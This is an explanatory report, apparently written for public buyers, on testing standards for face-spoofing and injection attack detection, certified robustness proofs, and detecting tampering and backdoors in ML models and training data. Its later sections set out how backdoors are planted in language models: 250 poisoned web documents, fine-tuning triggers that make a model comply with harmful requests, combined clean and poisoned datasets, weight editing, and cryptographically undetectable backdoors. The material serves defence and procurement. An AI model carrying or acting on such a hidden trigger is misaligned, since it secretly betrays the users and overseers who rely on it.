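NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set the American requirements for services that check the identity of people using government systems online. A service that collects biometrics remotely must have an IAPAR below 7%, measured in tests that conform to the 2023 edition of 30107-3. The service must have independent bodies, such as accredited laboratories or research institutions, periodically test its recognition and attack detection algorithms, and must publish the results. It must also assess performance in conditions substantially similar to those of actual use.

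Because the standard defines IAPAR for each species, the invented pensions system above would fail on masks, at 15%, even though its average of 5.7% looks like a pass. If attackers made 80,000 attempts, about as many as ID.me found in half a year, a system that passed with a rate just under 7% could still let through about 5,600.

The biometric requirements allow the face comparison to wrongly reject at most one in 100 genuine users, but set no such limit for the spoof detector. A supplier could therefore get below 7% by using a very strict threshold that turns away many honest applicants. To prevent this, a contract should cap the BPCER or the overall false reject rate, measured at the same threshold that the laboratory used for the attacks. The Department of Homeland Security's 3% is one precedent.

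NIST requires controls against injected and forged media but sets no pass mark. Services must look for signs of a false camera or a tampered device, check all applicants' submissions for signs of forgery, and test their automated analysis against available forgeries. If an agency that relies on a service asks, the service must disclose the kinds of forgery it tested and the miss rates. Agencies should request this information, because otherwise they will have no figure for how well the service detects forgeries.

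The European Union refers to a technical specification, ETSI TS 119 461, instead of writing the tests into law. The European Commission (2025) made it the reference, from 19 August 2027, for checking the identity of people who receive qualified certificates, which support legally recognised electronic signatures. Biometric Update's *EU publishes Implementing Act for remote EUDI Wallet onboarding* reports that remote enrolment in the EU's new digital identity wallets also relies on it. The specification requires suppliers to test injection attack detection and document the evidence. Europe has therefore gone further than the United States in requiring a test, but the laboratories' method for it is still provisional.

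### Injection standards and the laboratories

That method is CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). CEN, a European standards body, approved it for provisional use for an initial three years. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* called it the only formal specification in use for this purpose. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation, and a testing company expects it in 2027.

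CEN/TS 18099 grades attacks by the time and expertise they take, so a laboratory can lower an attack's grade once new tools make it easy. A buyer of a remote face check needs evidence under both this standard and ISO/IEC 30107-3, because the first leaves out presentation attacks and the second leaves out everything that happens after the camera. Neither covers a morphed photo that is already in a genuine passport. ISO/IEC has been preparing a third standard, 20059, for testing resistance to morphing.

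Several organisations sell the tests. iBeta, an American laboratory, began offering injection testing in June 2026. Ingenium Biometrics tested the supplier iProov (2025), which announced that it had passed at "Level 4 (High)". iBeta's staff, however, describe Level 3 as "High" in a sponsored Biometric Update article, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). A level number alone is therefore ambiguous, and until the numbering settles, a contract should specify the attacks or the named grade along with the edition.

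Ingenium is accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. An accreditation body examines whether a laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment and sound methods for particular kinds of test, so the buyer should check that the accreditation covers the test in question. Accreditation does not guarantee that two laboratories will get the same result. ISO/IEC warns that spoof detection error rates may not be reproducible elsewhere, because they depend so much on the tester's skill.

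Certification schemes add their own rules. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login and identity products, refers to the 2017 edition of 30107-3 in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), so a certificate under those rules does not by itself meet NIST's requirement for a test to the 2023 edition. In the United States, the Kantara Initiative certifies whole identity services against NIST's guidelines. Its new criteria include injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

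### Can other machine learning systems follow this precedent?

Certification was possible here largely because the task is narrow. The system has to decide whether the right living person is in front of the camera, and a tester holding a mask knows the correct answer. Testers can group physical fakes by how they are made, and each attempt takes materials and time. The laboratory can attack the finished product as a criminal would, without the model's weights, so it avoids the access problem that limits tests of hosted classifiers.

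Even so, the list of attacks is never complete. ISO/IEC estimates that a tester could define tens of thousands of species of fake fingerprint from current materials by varying properties such as thickness, moisture and age. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results would still not apply to new materials. Small changes to hardware or software can also make earlier measurements useless. A buyer should therefore tie a certificate to the release and devices in use, and require a new test when either changes or a new kind of attack appears.

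General-purpose language models lack most of these conditions. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on who is asking and why, so two testers may disagree about whether an attack succeeded. An attacker can reword a jailbreak endlessly with almost no effort, and jailbreaks have no obvious equivalent of species that a laboratory could use to report which attacks it had covered. Without an agreed method, an accreditation body has no standard for assessing a laboratory.

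A buyer can meet some of these conditions by buying a narrower system. If an assistant can only choose which of twelve forms to send to a member of the public, every test has a right answer, and the laboratory can count wrong forms much as it counts accepted masks in spoofing tests. The laboratory would still have to choose which manipulative messages to try.

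## When can resistance to manipulated inputs be proved, and what does the proof cover?

Unlike a test, a proof covers attacks that nobody has tried, as long as the change to the input stays within a stated limit. Developers can currently prove resistance for classifiers that take a vote over noisy copies of each input, and for networks that software can analyse directly. For photographs, the limit is usually so small that few real attackers would stay within it. The most useful proofs are for small networks that take only a few numbers as input.

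### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing puts the answer to a vote over many noisy copies of an image. The noise affects every colour value and follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, and its standard deviation, σ, sets its strength. The certified radius, within which the winner cannot change, is

> R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. Colour values run from 0 to 1. The size of a change is its straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value.

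The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier that divides images along a flat boundary. Suppose an image lies at distance d from that boundary. A noisy copy stays on the same side with probability p = Φ(d/σ), so d = σΦ⁻¹(p). If an attacker moves the image by less than d, more than half of the noisy copies still fall on the original side and the majority vote does not change. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no classifier with the same p can be overturned by a smaller change, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size or design. Lecuyer and colleagues had derived an earlier version from differential privacy, a provable limit on what a model reveals about any one record.

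If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, each value can move by 0.64 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.0017. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is 0.42 of a brightness step, which is too small for an ordinary image file to record. If the attacker concentrates the change instead, turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or 1.73, which exceeds the radius. The standard ImageNet attack test, which lets every value move by four steps, allows a total change of about 6.1.

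Stronger noise increases σ, but it also hides detail in the image, so the classifier makes more mistakes and p falls.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a real network, so the software estimates it from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the winning label, p is at least 0.866 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius to report is 0.55, rather than the 0.64 that would apply if p were exactly 0.9. The certificate takes 1,000 classifications to produce and has up to a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. A supplier might certify the voting system but deliver the classifier without the vote, because it runs far faster, and that version has no guarantee.

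### Bounding a network's outputs

The other method is to analyse the network's calculations. A verification tool takes a range of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the range in which each result must lie. The simplest version, interval bounds, records only a lowest and highest value for each unit in the network.

Suppose a network takes one number, x, between −1 and 1, and approves a claim if its output is positive. It has two inner units, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is 1.5 − a − b. The tool calculates that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between −0.5 and 1.5. That range includes negative numbers, so the tool hasn't proved that the network approves every claim, although the true output never falls below 0.5. The lower bound is too loose because the tool bounds a and b separately, which allows both to be 1 even though no value of x makes that possible.

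Branch-and-bound solves this by splitting the problem. When x is between 0 and 1, b is 0 and the output lies between 0.5 and 1.5. When x is between −1 and 0, a is 0 and the bounds are the same. The output is positive in both halves, which proves that the network approves every claim in the range. In a larger network, the tool keeps splitting whichever pieces it can't settle. Each split can double the work, so the tool runs out of time on hard problems. The leading tools also track how each unit depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds, so they need fewer splits.

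A developer can avoid this search by building the network so that its sensitivity has a known limit, called a Lipschitz constant. If no score can change by more than L times the size of the change in the input, and the winning label leads by a margin m, then no input change smaller than m/(2L) can alter which label wins. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how such networks provide a certificate using only the computation of a single ordinary run.

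### What verification tools can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for these tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools performed on rented cloud machines. In each task, a tool received a network, a range of inputs and a property the outputs should have. It could prove the property, find a counterexample (an input that violates it) or run out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

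The table gives the winner's results on seven sets of tasks.

| Network's job | Weights | Input values | Time limit per task | Proved | Counter-example | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sorting sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware detection | 0.1–1.5 million | 4,000 | 100 seconds | 121 | 29 | 0 |
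| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,400 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small photographs, transformer design | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Full-size photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds to complete a proof on the collision avoidance problems. When researchers first set these problems, some took days and others never finished. The 200-class photographs typically took 20 to 40 seconds each.

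The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the table has 138 million, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, but some of those tasks allowed a change to only one pixel. Transformers, the design behind language models, are harder because they combine values in ways that are difficult to bound. The winner failed on 77 of 200 tasks involving transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights, and commercial language models have billions of weights. These shares aren't success rates for ordinary images, because the designers of several sets removed the easy cases.

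The counterexamples can be as valuable to a buyer as the proofs. The collision-avoidance networks violated 47 of the 186 properties. In another set, the designers had hidden harmful inputs that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while a simple tool using projected gradient descent found none.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no change within the limit would make it wrong. It can underestimate the classifier's real accuracy under attack, because a tool may fail to prove that an input is resistant even when it is. The real accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy and the robust accuracy measured in testing.

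For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six image classifiers using the latest methods for making networks easier to verify. α,β-CROWN then ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per classifier. The table shows the best certified result for each limit. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Largest change to each colour value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images unsettled |
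|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The best classifier tested on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 gets about 94% of ordinary images right and 73% under attack. A buyer who insists on a proof at that limit would therefore give up more than 36 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. Verification is also slow. Across the six classifiers, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, and those alone used nearly 35 days of machine time.

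Other methods give higher figures for other kinds of limit. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures a change by adding up the changes to all the colour values. It reports a certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% for a total change of 0.5 and 76.1% for a total of 3, enough to turn one black pixel white. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method is also nearly ten times faster, because it replaces much of the sampling with a straight-line approximation of the network around each image. The approximation differs from the real network, so the figures are estimates unless the supplier has proved a bound on the error, and a buyer should ask whether it has.

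On ImageNet, networks with a built-in Lipschitz limit used to perform poorly. *LipNeXt* (2026) enlarged them to a billion weights and beat earlier work by 8% at a straight-line radius of 1 and by 3% at a radius of 0.14. Both radii are far smaller than the change the usual ImageNet attack test allows.

A system can resist many more manipulated inputs in tests than it can be proved to resist. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared test results with proofs for detectors that look for attacks in network traffic. The detectors withstood 91% to 100% of the manipulated inputs, but their certified accuracy was only 59% to 82%. The test attack was fairly weak and was developed on a substitute model, so a stronger one would probably narrow the gap. The test figures also count only inputs that the detectors had classified correctly before manipulation.

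### A statistical certificate

A buyer may care more about how often an attack would succeed across all the inputs a service receives than about any one image. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) offer a certificate for that rate. They set two limits in advance: α, the largest acceptable share of inputs on which the attack turns a right answer wrong, and ζ, the largest acceptable chance of certifying a model whose true share is above α. In their experiments, α was 10% and ζ was 5%.

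The tester chooses one attack, fixes its strength and lists the settings an attacker might use, such as the number and size of its steps. The tester then runs the attack on a sample of inputs not used in training. For each combination of settings, a formula gives a p-value, an upper bound on the chance of seeing so few successes if the attack's true success rate were above α. The model passes only if the largest p-value is no more than ζ. With 1,000 images, a model can pass if the most effective settings succeed on about 80 (8%). Trying every combination takes too long for a large model, so Feng and colleagues use a search method that concentrates on the most dangerous settings, and tighten the pass mark slightly to allow for the search's errors.

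The certificate assumes that the sample comes from the same population as the inputs the system will receive in use. This is doubtful when attackers choose the inputs, since a fraudster can look for the photograph that is easiest to manipulate. The certificate also covers only the named attack, at the chosen strength and with the listed settings. A PROSAC certificate for projected gradient descent would not apply to the stronger AutoAttack. PROSAC is a carefully analysed test, but unlike a certified radius, it gives no protection against unknown attacks. The 5% limit applies to the testing procedure, so if a buyer tests many unsafe products, up to one in 20 could pass.

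### What a proof leaves out

Most proofs for images do not cover physical changes, such as a wig or a different camera angle. Researchers can prove resistance to some of these, but only when the changes are tiny. One benchmark in VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, covers a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 degrees. The winner proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties.

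Most proofs also concern one input at a time. A supplier's figure of 66% certified accuracy describes the test images, and each new photograph needs its own certificate. A smoothed or Lipschitz-limited classifier can issue a certificate with every answer, but a tool that may need 1,000 seconds per image cannot keep up with a busy service. A certificate shows only that nearby images get the same answer, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

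The network that the proof covers is often only one part of the product. In the chatbot set, a large language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses them to categorise the sentence. The proof covers only the classifier, and only for inputs inside a box around the numbers that the researchers got from rewording a sentence. If an attacker finds a rewording that the language model places outside the box, the proof doesn't apply. The same problem arises when software crops or resizes a photograph before it reaches the classifier.

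Verification tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner had one such error, and a tool with a faulty output routine had 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. Ladner and colleagues note that this set may not expose faulty proofs, because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples. ACT had ten errors on other sets, so a buyer shouldn't rely on its perfect score unless a second tool gives the same results.

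Rounding is a further problem because many tools treat arithmetic as exact, while computers round at almost every step. An input very close to the limit can therefore satisfy a property on one machine and violate it on another. The organisers handled this by fixing the software versions and hardware used to check counterexamples. A buyer could require the supplier to verify the network in the form it will run in and to leave a small safety margin.

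### Where could a buyer demand a proof?

Engineers normally certify aircraft software by tracing every line of code to a requirement. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) at the aviation company Xwing explain that this fails for a neural network, because its behaviour depends on weights learned in training. They wanted to certify a camera system that detects other aircraft, but found formal proof impractical because the tools didn't scale to large vision networks and nobody can write "works in any weather" as a mathematical property. They proposed statistical testing instead, using images from separate flights, preferably collected by an independent party.

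Collision avoidance is much better suited to proof. The networks in VNN-COMP take five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. A tool can check whether the advice is acceptable for every situation in a region, instead of checking small changes around single examples. Another set of networks, for control systems, had two to six inputs and up to 4,000 weights. The winning tool settled all 12 tasks for these networks over the entire permitted range, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

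A public buyer could ask for similar proofs when a small network takes a few numbers as input. For example, an agriculture ministry might buy a network that rates the fraud risk of fuel subsidy claims from six figures, including the litres claimed and the area farmed. The contract could require a proof that, for any permitted values of the other five figures, claiming more litres never lowers the risk score. This would stop a farmer from inflating a claim to make it look less suspicious. The ministry should expect early versions of the network to fail, because VNN-COMP had 50 tasks on whether the collision-avoidance networks respond in a consistent direction, and the tools found a counterexample in every one. The ministry should also ask whether a simple formula would be enough, because its staff could check a formula by reading it.

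The ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover how to assess the robustness of neural networks, but the buyer would still have to state which property must hold and for what range of inputs. For a classifier of ordinary photographs, a buyer can ask for certified accuracy as extra evidence, but requiring it would exclude nearly every accurate product.

Whether the buyer can recheck a proof depends on the method. Feng and colleagues point out that tools that bound a network's outputs need its design and weights, while smoothing needs neither. An engineer who has the weights can load the network and the property into one of the competition's tools, most of which are public, and run it on a rented machine. If the supplier won't hand over the weights, an independent laboratory could do this in confidence, but it would also have to confirm that the network it checked is the one the supplier delivers. The tools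 don't yet produce proofs in a standard form that a separate program could check, though Ladner and colleagues name such a form as a longer-term goal for the competition. A counterexample is much easier to confirm, because the buyer only has to submit it to the system and check the answer.

A buyer with only query access can recalculate a smoothing certificate by adding noise to perhaps 1,000 copies of each photograph, sending them to the service and counting the labels it returns. The service must label each copy separately and must not change during the test. The buyer could also add the noise and count the labels permanently on its own computers, which would provide a guarantee for a hosted classifier that it can't inspect. This works only if the developer trained the classifier on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that three earlier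 smoothing methods certified 56% to 70% of CIFAR-10 images at the smallest radius with such training, but only 10% to 13% without it, which is little better than guessing among ten classes.

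## Can a buyer tell whether a model or its training data was tampered with?

The tests and proofs described so far start with the delivered model, but an attacker may have corrupted it months earlier. A buyer can check that a model file is the one its supplier released. But no known method can show that the model has no backdoor, because the attacker chooses the trigger and a tester has to guess it.

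### How a backdoor gets into a model

If every training photograph with a certain sticker has the label "approved", the model can reduce its errors by linking the sticker to approval. It still learns the usual patterns from the other photographs, so it behaves normally when the sticker is absent.

An ordinary accuracy test misses a backdoor unless the test sample happens to contain the trigger. Searching for the trigger by trial and error is impractical without a clue, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion sequences of even three words.

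Checking the training labels for mistakes may not help either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators planted backdoors in software that detects malicious PDF files. They added the trigger only to harmless files and left those files correctly labelled, so a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the labels. Because the model learned to associate the trigger with harmless files, an attacker could add the trigger to a malicious file to get it through.

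Some attackers can plant a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished model, without touching the training data. One such method, BadEdit, used only 15 examples and their poisoned counterparts. The language models it altered performed almost as well as before, and the backdoor often worked on nearly 100% of inputs containing the trigger. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the network's design, but this is easier to catch because an inspector can compare the design with the published one.

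### How many poisoned documents does an attacker need?

Developers train large language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

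The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models got more text, as is common practice. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

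The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to supply about 600 times as much.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. They gave a model with 8 billion weights a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000. The backdoored model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

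Spot checks of training data are therefore weak evidence. If all documents are of similar length, an inspector who reads 10,000 random documents from the 13-billion-weight model's training set has less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250. The inspector would have to read more than 400,000 for an even chance.

The study shows that a large training set does not dilute poison as people had assumed, but it leaves open whether 250 web pages would compromise a commercial assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor more useful to an attacker might need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

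### Why screening the data is not enough

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a supplier's screen for harmful content and still make a model misaligned, meaning that the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

Screening each dataset separately has a further weakness, because clean data can strengthen a poisoned set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, showed this with a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, without the patch. The resulting classifier read patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7" only 9.8% of the time. The researchers then added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled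 images of 0 to 4, and the figure rose to 60.5%. (Patched images of 0 to 4 came out as "7" almost every time in both cases.)

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned set, the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so the model can learn to associate the label "7" with either the patch or the digit. In the clean images, those digits appear without the patch and are not labelled "7", so the model learns to associate that label with the patch.

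The researchers found a similar effect in a language model with 8 billion weights. They poisoned its training data with 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer everything in German. After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German 72% of the time if the user had a certain name, and never otherwise. None of the lists contained a German word, so a reviewer would have found nothing to remove.

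A supplier that buys data from several contractors could therefore test each batch, find no effect, and still create a backdoor by combining them. It should also test a model trained on the full mixture, although that test can miss the backdoor too. Clarke and colleagues used small models and data they had constructed, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. They propose that suppliers remove any tags or templates that reveal an example's source before mixing datasets, but they have not tested this.

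### Can inspectors find a backdoor in a finished model?

The most thorough attempt to answer this question was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. NIST and other evaluators trained sets of models, some clean and some with backdoors, and contracted teams wrote software to tell them apart. One set contained 288 classifiers of street signs, half of them backdoored. In each round, the teams could practise on some of the models, while NIST kept the rest secret and used them to test the teams' software on isolated machines.

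The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and works best when the model is small and the inspector has similar models known to be clean or backdoored. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave consistently. It needs far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

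The table gives the best trigger inversion result that Reese and colleagues list for each selected round. The score, AUC, is the probability that the software rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Round | Type of model | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifier | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Classifier of opinions in text | 0.95 |
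| September 2022 | Image classifier | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Object detector | 0.93 |
| November 2023 | Android malware detector | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detector of malicious network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Language model | 1.00 |

A detector that scores above 0.9 can still give a buyer many false alarms. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but also flags 10% of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag nine of the ten backdoored ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones.

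The perfect score for language models is also less reassuring than it looks, because that round included only backdoors that worked on more than 95% of inputs containing their trigger. An attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a backdoor that works one time in three. Evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text, where the median fall in AUC was under 0.05.

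TrojAI's teams also usually had example models from the same round, which a buyer would lack. Their detectors were sensitive to details such as the training settings, and a method that worked on images often failed on text. Some clean models set off false alarms because they had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these shortcuts much like a planted trigger. The programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion weights, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and too expensive to run for today's much larger models. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody can be sure of removing it completely.

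A scan is still worthwhile for a small classifier if the supplier provides the weights. If the software recovers a trigger, an engineer can add it to ordinary inputs and see whether the model misbehaves. If it does, that is strong evidence of a flaw, whether planted or accidental. A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no such flaw.

The buyer can make the scan more effective by requiring the supplier to name the exact public model it started from, if there was one. The inspector can then examine only what fine-tuning changed, which TrojAI's evaluators found much easier. This doesn't help if the original model already had a backdoor.

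### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better software will not enable buyers to detect all tampering. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors if some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. "Efficient" here means that the computing time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem.

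"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

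One version of the backdoor works in any classifier and relies on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. The company builds a signature check into the model and hides a valid signature in the small changes to the application. A tester with only query access would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which this model differs from the original. The proof assumes nobody can forge signatures efficiently. It does not apply to an inspector with white-box access, who might notice the added check.

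Another version of the attack remains hidden even from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. To tell these from genuinely random numbers, the inspector would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single inner layer. They left open whether the proof extends to other popular training methods, so this result does not cover today's language models.

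They also considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it:

- The buyer could supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the training method. Producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the approach doesn't suit a buyer who also relies on the supplier's expertise.
- The buyer could train the model a little further, but a signature-based backdoor can be built to survive this.
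- The buyer could add random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing. This works only if the buyer knows roughly how large a change activates the backdoor, and a supplier who knows the noise level can plan for it.

An attacker who can only poison the training labels is more limited, because they can't plant a working rule that nobody else could reconstruct. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that if a model can learn a trigger rule from labelled examples, so can a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues enter through the random numbers or the structure of the model, so the two results are consistent.

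Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule from examples of the trigger, not discovering that the backdoor exists, so it is most useful after an incident. A contract can prepare for an incident by requiring the supplier to keep a copy of every release and, where privacy law allows, a log of inputs.

### What does a signature on a model prove?

Digital signatures can be used to hide a backdoor, but they are also the best tool for checking that a file has arrived unchanged. The supplier computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer computes the hash of the file it received and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature. This takes minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

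In an invented example, a benefits agency buys a model to sort letters into "urgent" and "routine". In January, the supplier hires a contractor to label old letters, and one of the contractor's staff slips in some poisoned ones. In February, the supplier downloads a public language model and fine-tunes it on the letters. The supplier signs the finished model file in March, and the agency downloads it in April and checks the signature.

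The signature check proves only that the file has not changed since someone with the supplier's key signed it. If a hacker replaces the file on the download server in April, the check fails and the agency knows not to install it. But the check passes despite the poisoned letters, because the supplier signed a model that already contained the backdoor. It would also pass if the public model had a backdoor, if an intruder altered the file before the supplier signed it, or if a thief signed a file with the supplier's key.

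The agency also has to get the public key from a trustworthy source, such as the contract, because a hacker who controls the download page could replace both the key and the file. Older releases also have valid signatures, so the agency should check that the file's hash matches that of the release it tested and accepted.

With a hosted model, the agency never receives the model file, so it has nothing to hash. It has to trust the supplier's statement about which version is running, or pay an independent inspector to verify this at the supplier's premises.

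### What Australia tells buyers to ask

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) is guidance on supply-chain risks from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency. The agency revised it in March 2026, with the backing of agencies in seven other countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States. The first edition cited research finding that about 25% of organisations had suffered data poisoning. The revision mentions only "several organisations", so the guidance is a poor basis for estimating how common the attack is.

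The guidance lists a key question for each risk and suggests that buyers use its contents to question suppliers. The table shortens seven of these questions and omits those on data quality, data leaks, evasion and hardware that don't concern tampering. The last two columns suggest evidence to request and how far a buyer could check it.

| Question for the supplier | Evidence to request | What the buyer can check |
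|---|---|---|
| Where does your training data come from? | A list of datasets, with versions and hashes | Little without access to the data |
| How do you know nobody tampered with the data? | Hashes, access records, screening results | That the data have not changed since the supplier hashed them, but not that they were clean |
| How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised? | A signature and a safe file format | Both, using its own staff |
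| How do you know nobody maliciously modified the model? | A signature, build records, the name of the original model | Changes after signing; a scan may find some earlier ones |
| Could the model be hiding malware? | A safe file format and a scanner report | The format fully; a scanner can miss new hiding methods |
| Does the accompanying software add weaknesses? | A list of software components | Most of it, by comparing the list with the installed software and known flaws |
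| How do you manage other companies' poor security? | Audit rights and a duty to report incidents | Practices at the time of an audit |

A safe file format is the easiest of these to require. Some common formats let a model file contain program code, which can run as soon as someone opens the file. The Directorate reports that people still upload malicious files of this kind to popular model-sharing sites without security checks flagging them. Formats that store only weights prevent such attacks, and the Directorate finds that they rarely have significant drawbacks. However, they don't protect against backdoors, because a backdoor consists of ordinary weights.

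The 2026 revision also tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and data used to make a product, alongside the equivalent list for software. Such a list helps a buyer find out quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects its system. The buyer can check a named public model by comparing hashes, if the supplier provides the original file. The entry for training data is much harder to check and may be too vague to be useful, since "public web text" would be an accurate description whether or not the data included 250 poisoned documents.

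Build records can provide stronger evidence. The Directorate recommends reproducible builds, in which the developer releases the components and instructions so that a user can recreate the model and compare the hashes. This is realistic for a small classifier if the supplier fixes every setting, including the random numbers, but almost no public body could afford to repeat the training of a large language model. A matching hash would show that the supplier used the stated data and method, but if the data was poisoned, the rebuilt model would contain the same backdoor.

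A buyer with a small, well-defined task can go further by collecting and labelling the training data itself, then having the model trained from scratch with random numbers the buyer chooses. The buyer would still need to control who can alter the data and check that the supplier followed its instructions. A rebuild by an independent laboratory would be good evidence that the supplier did.

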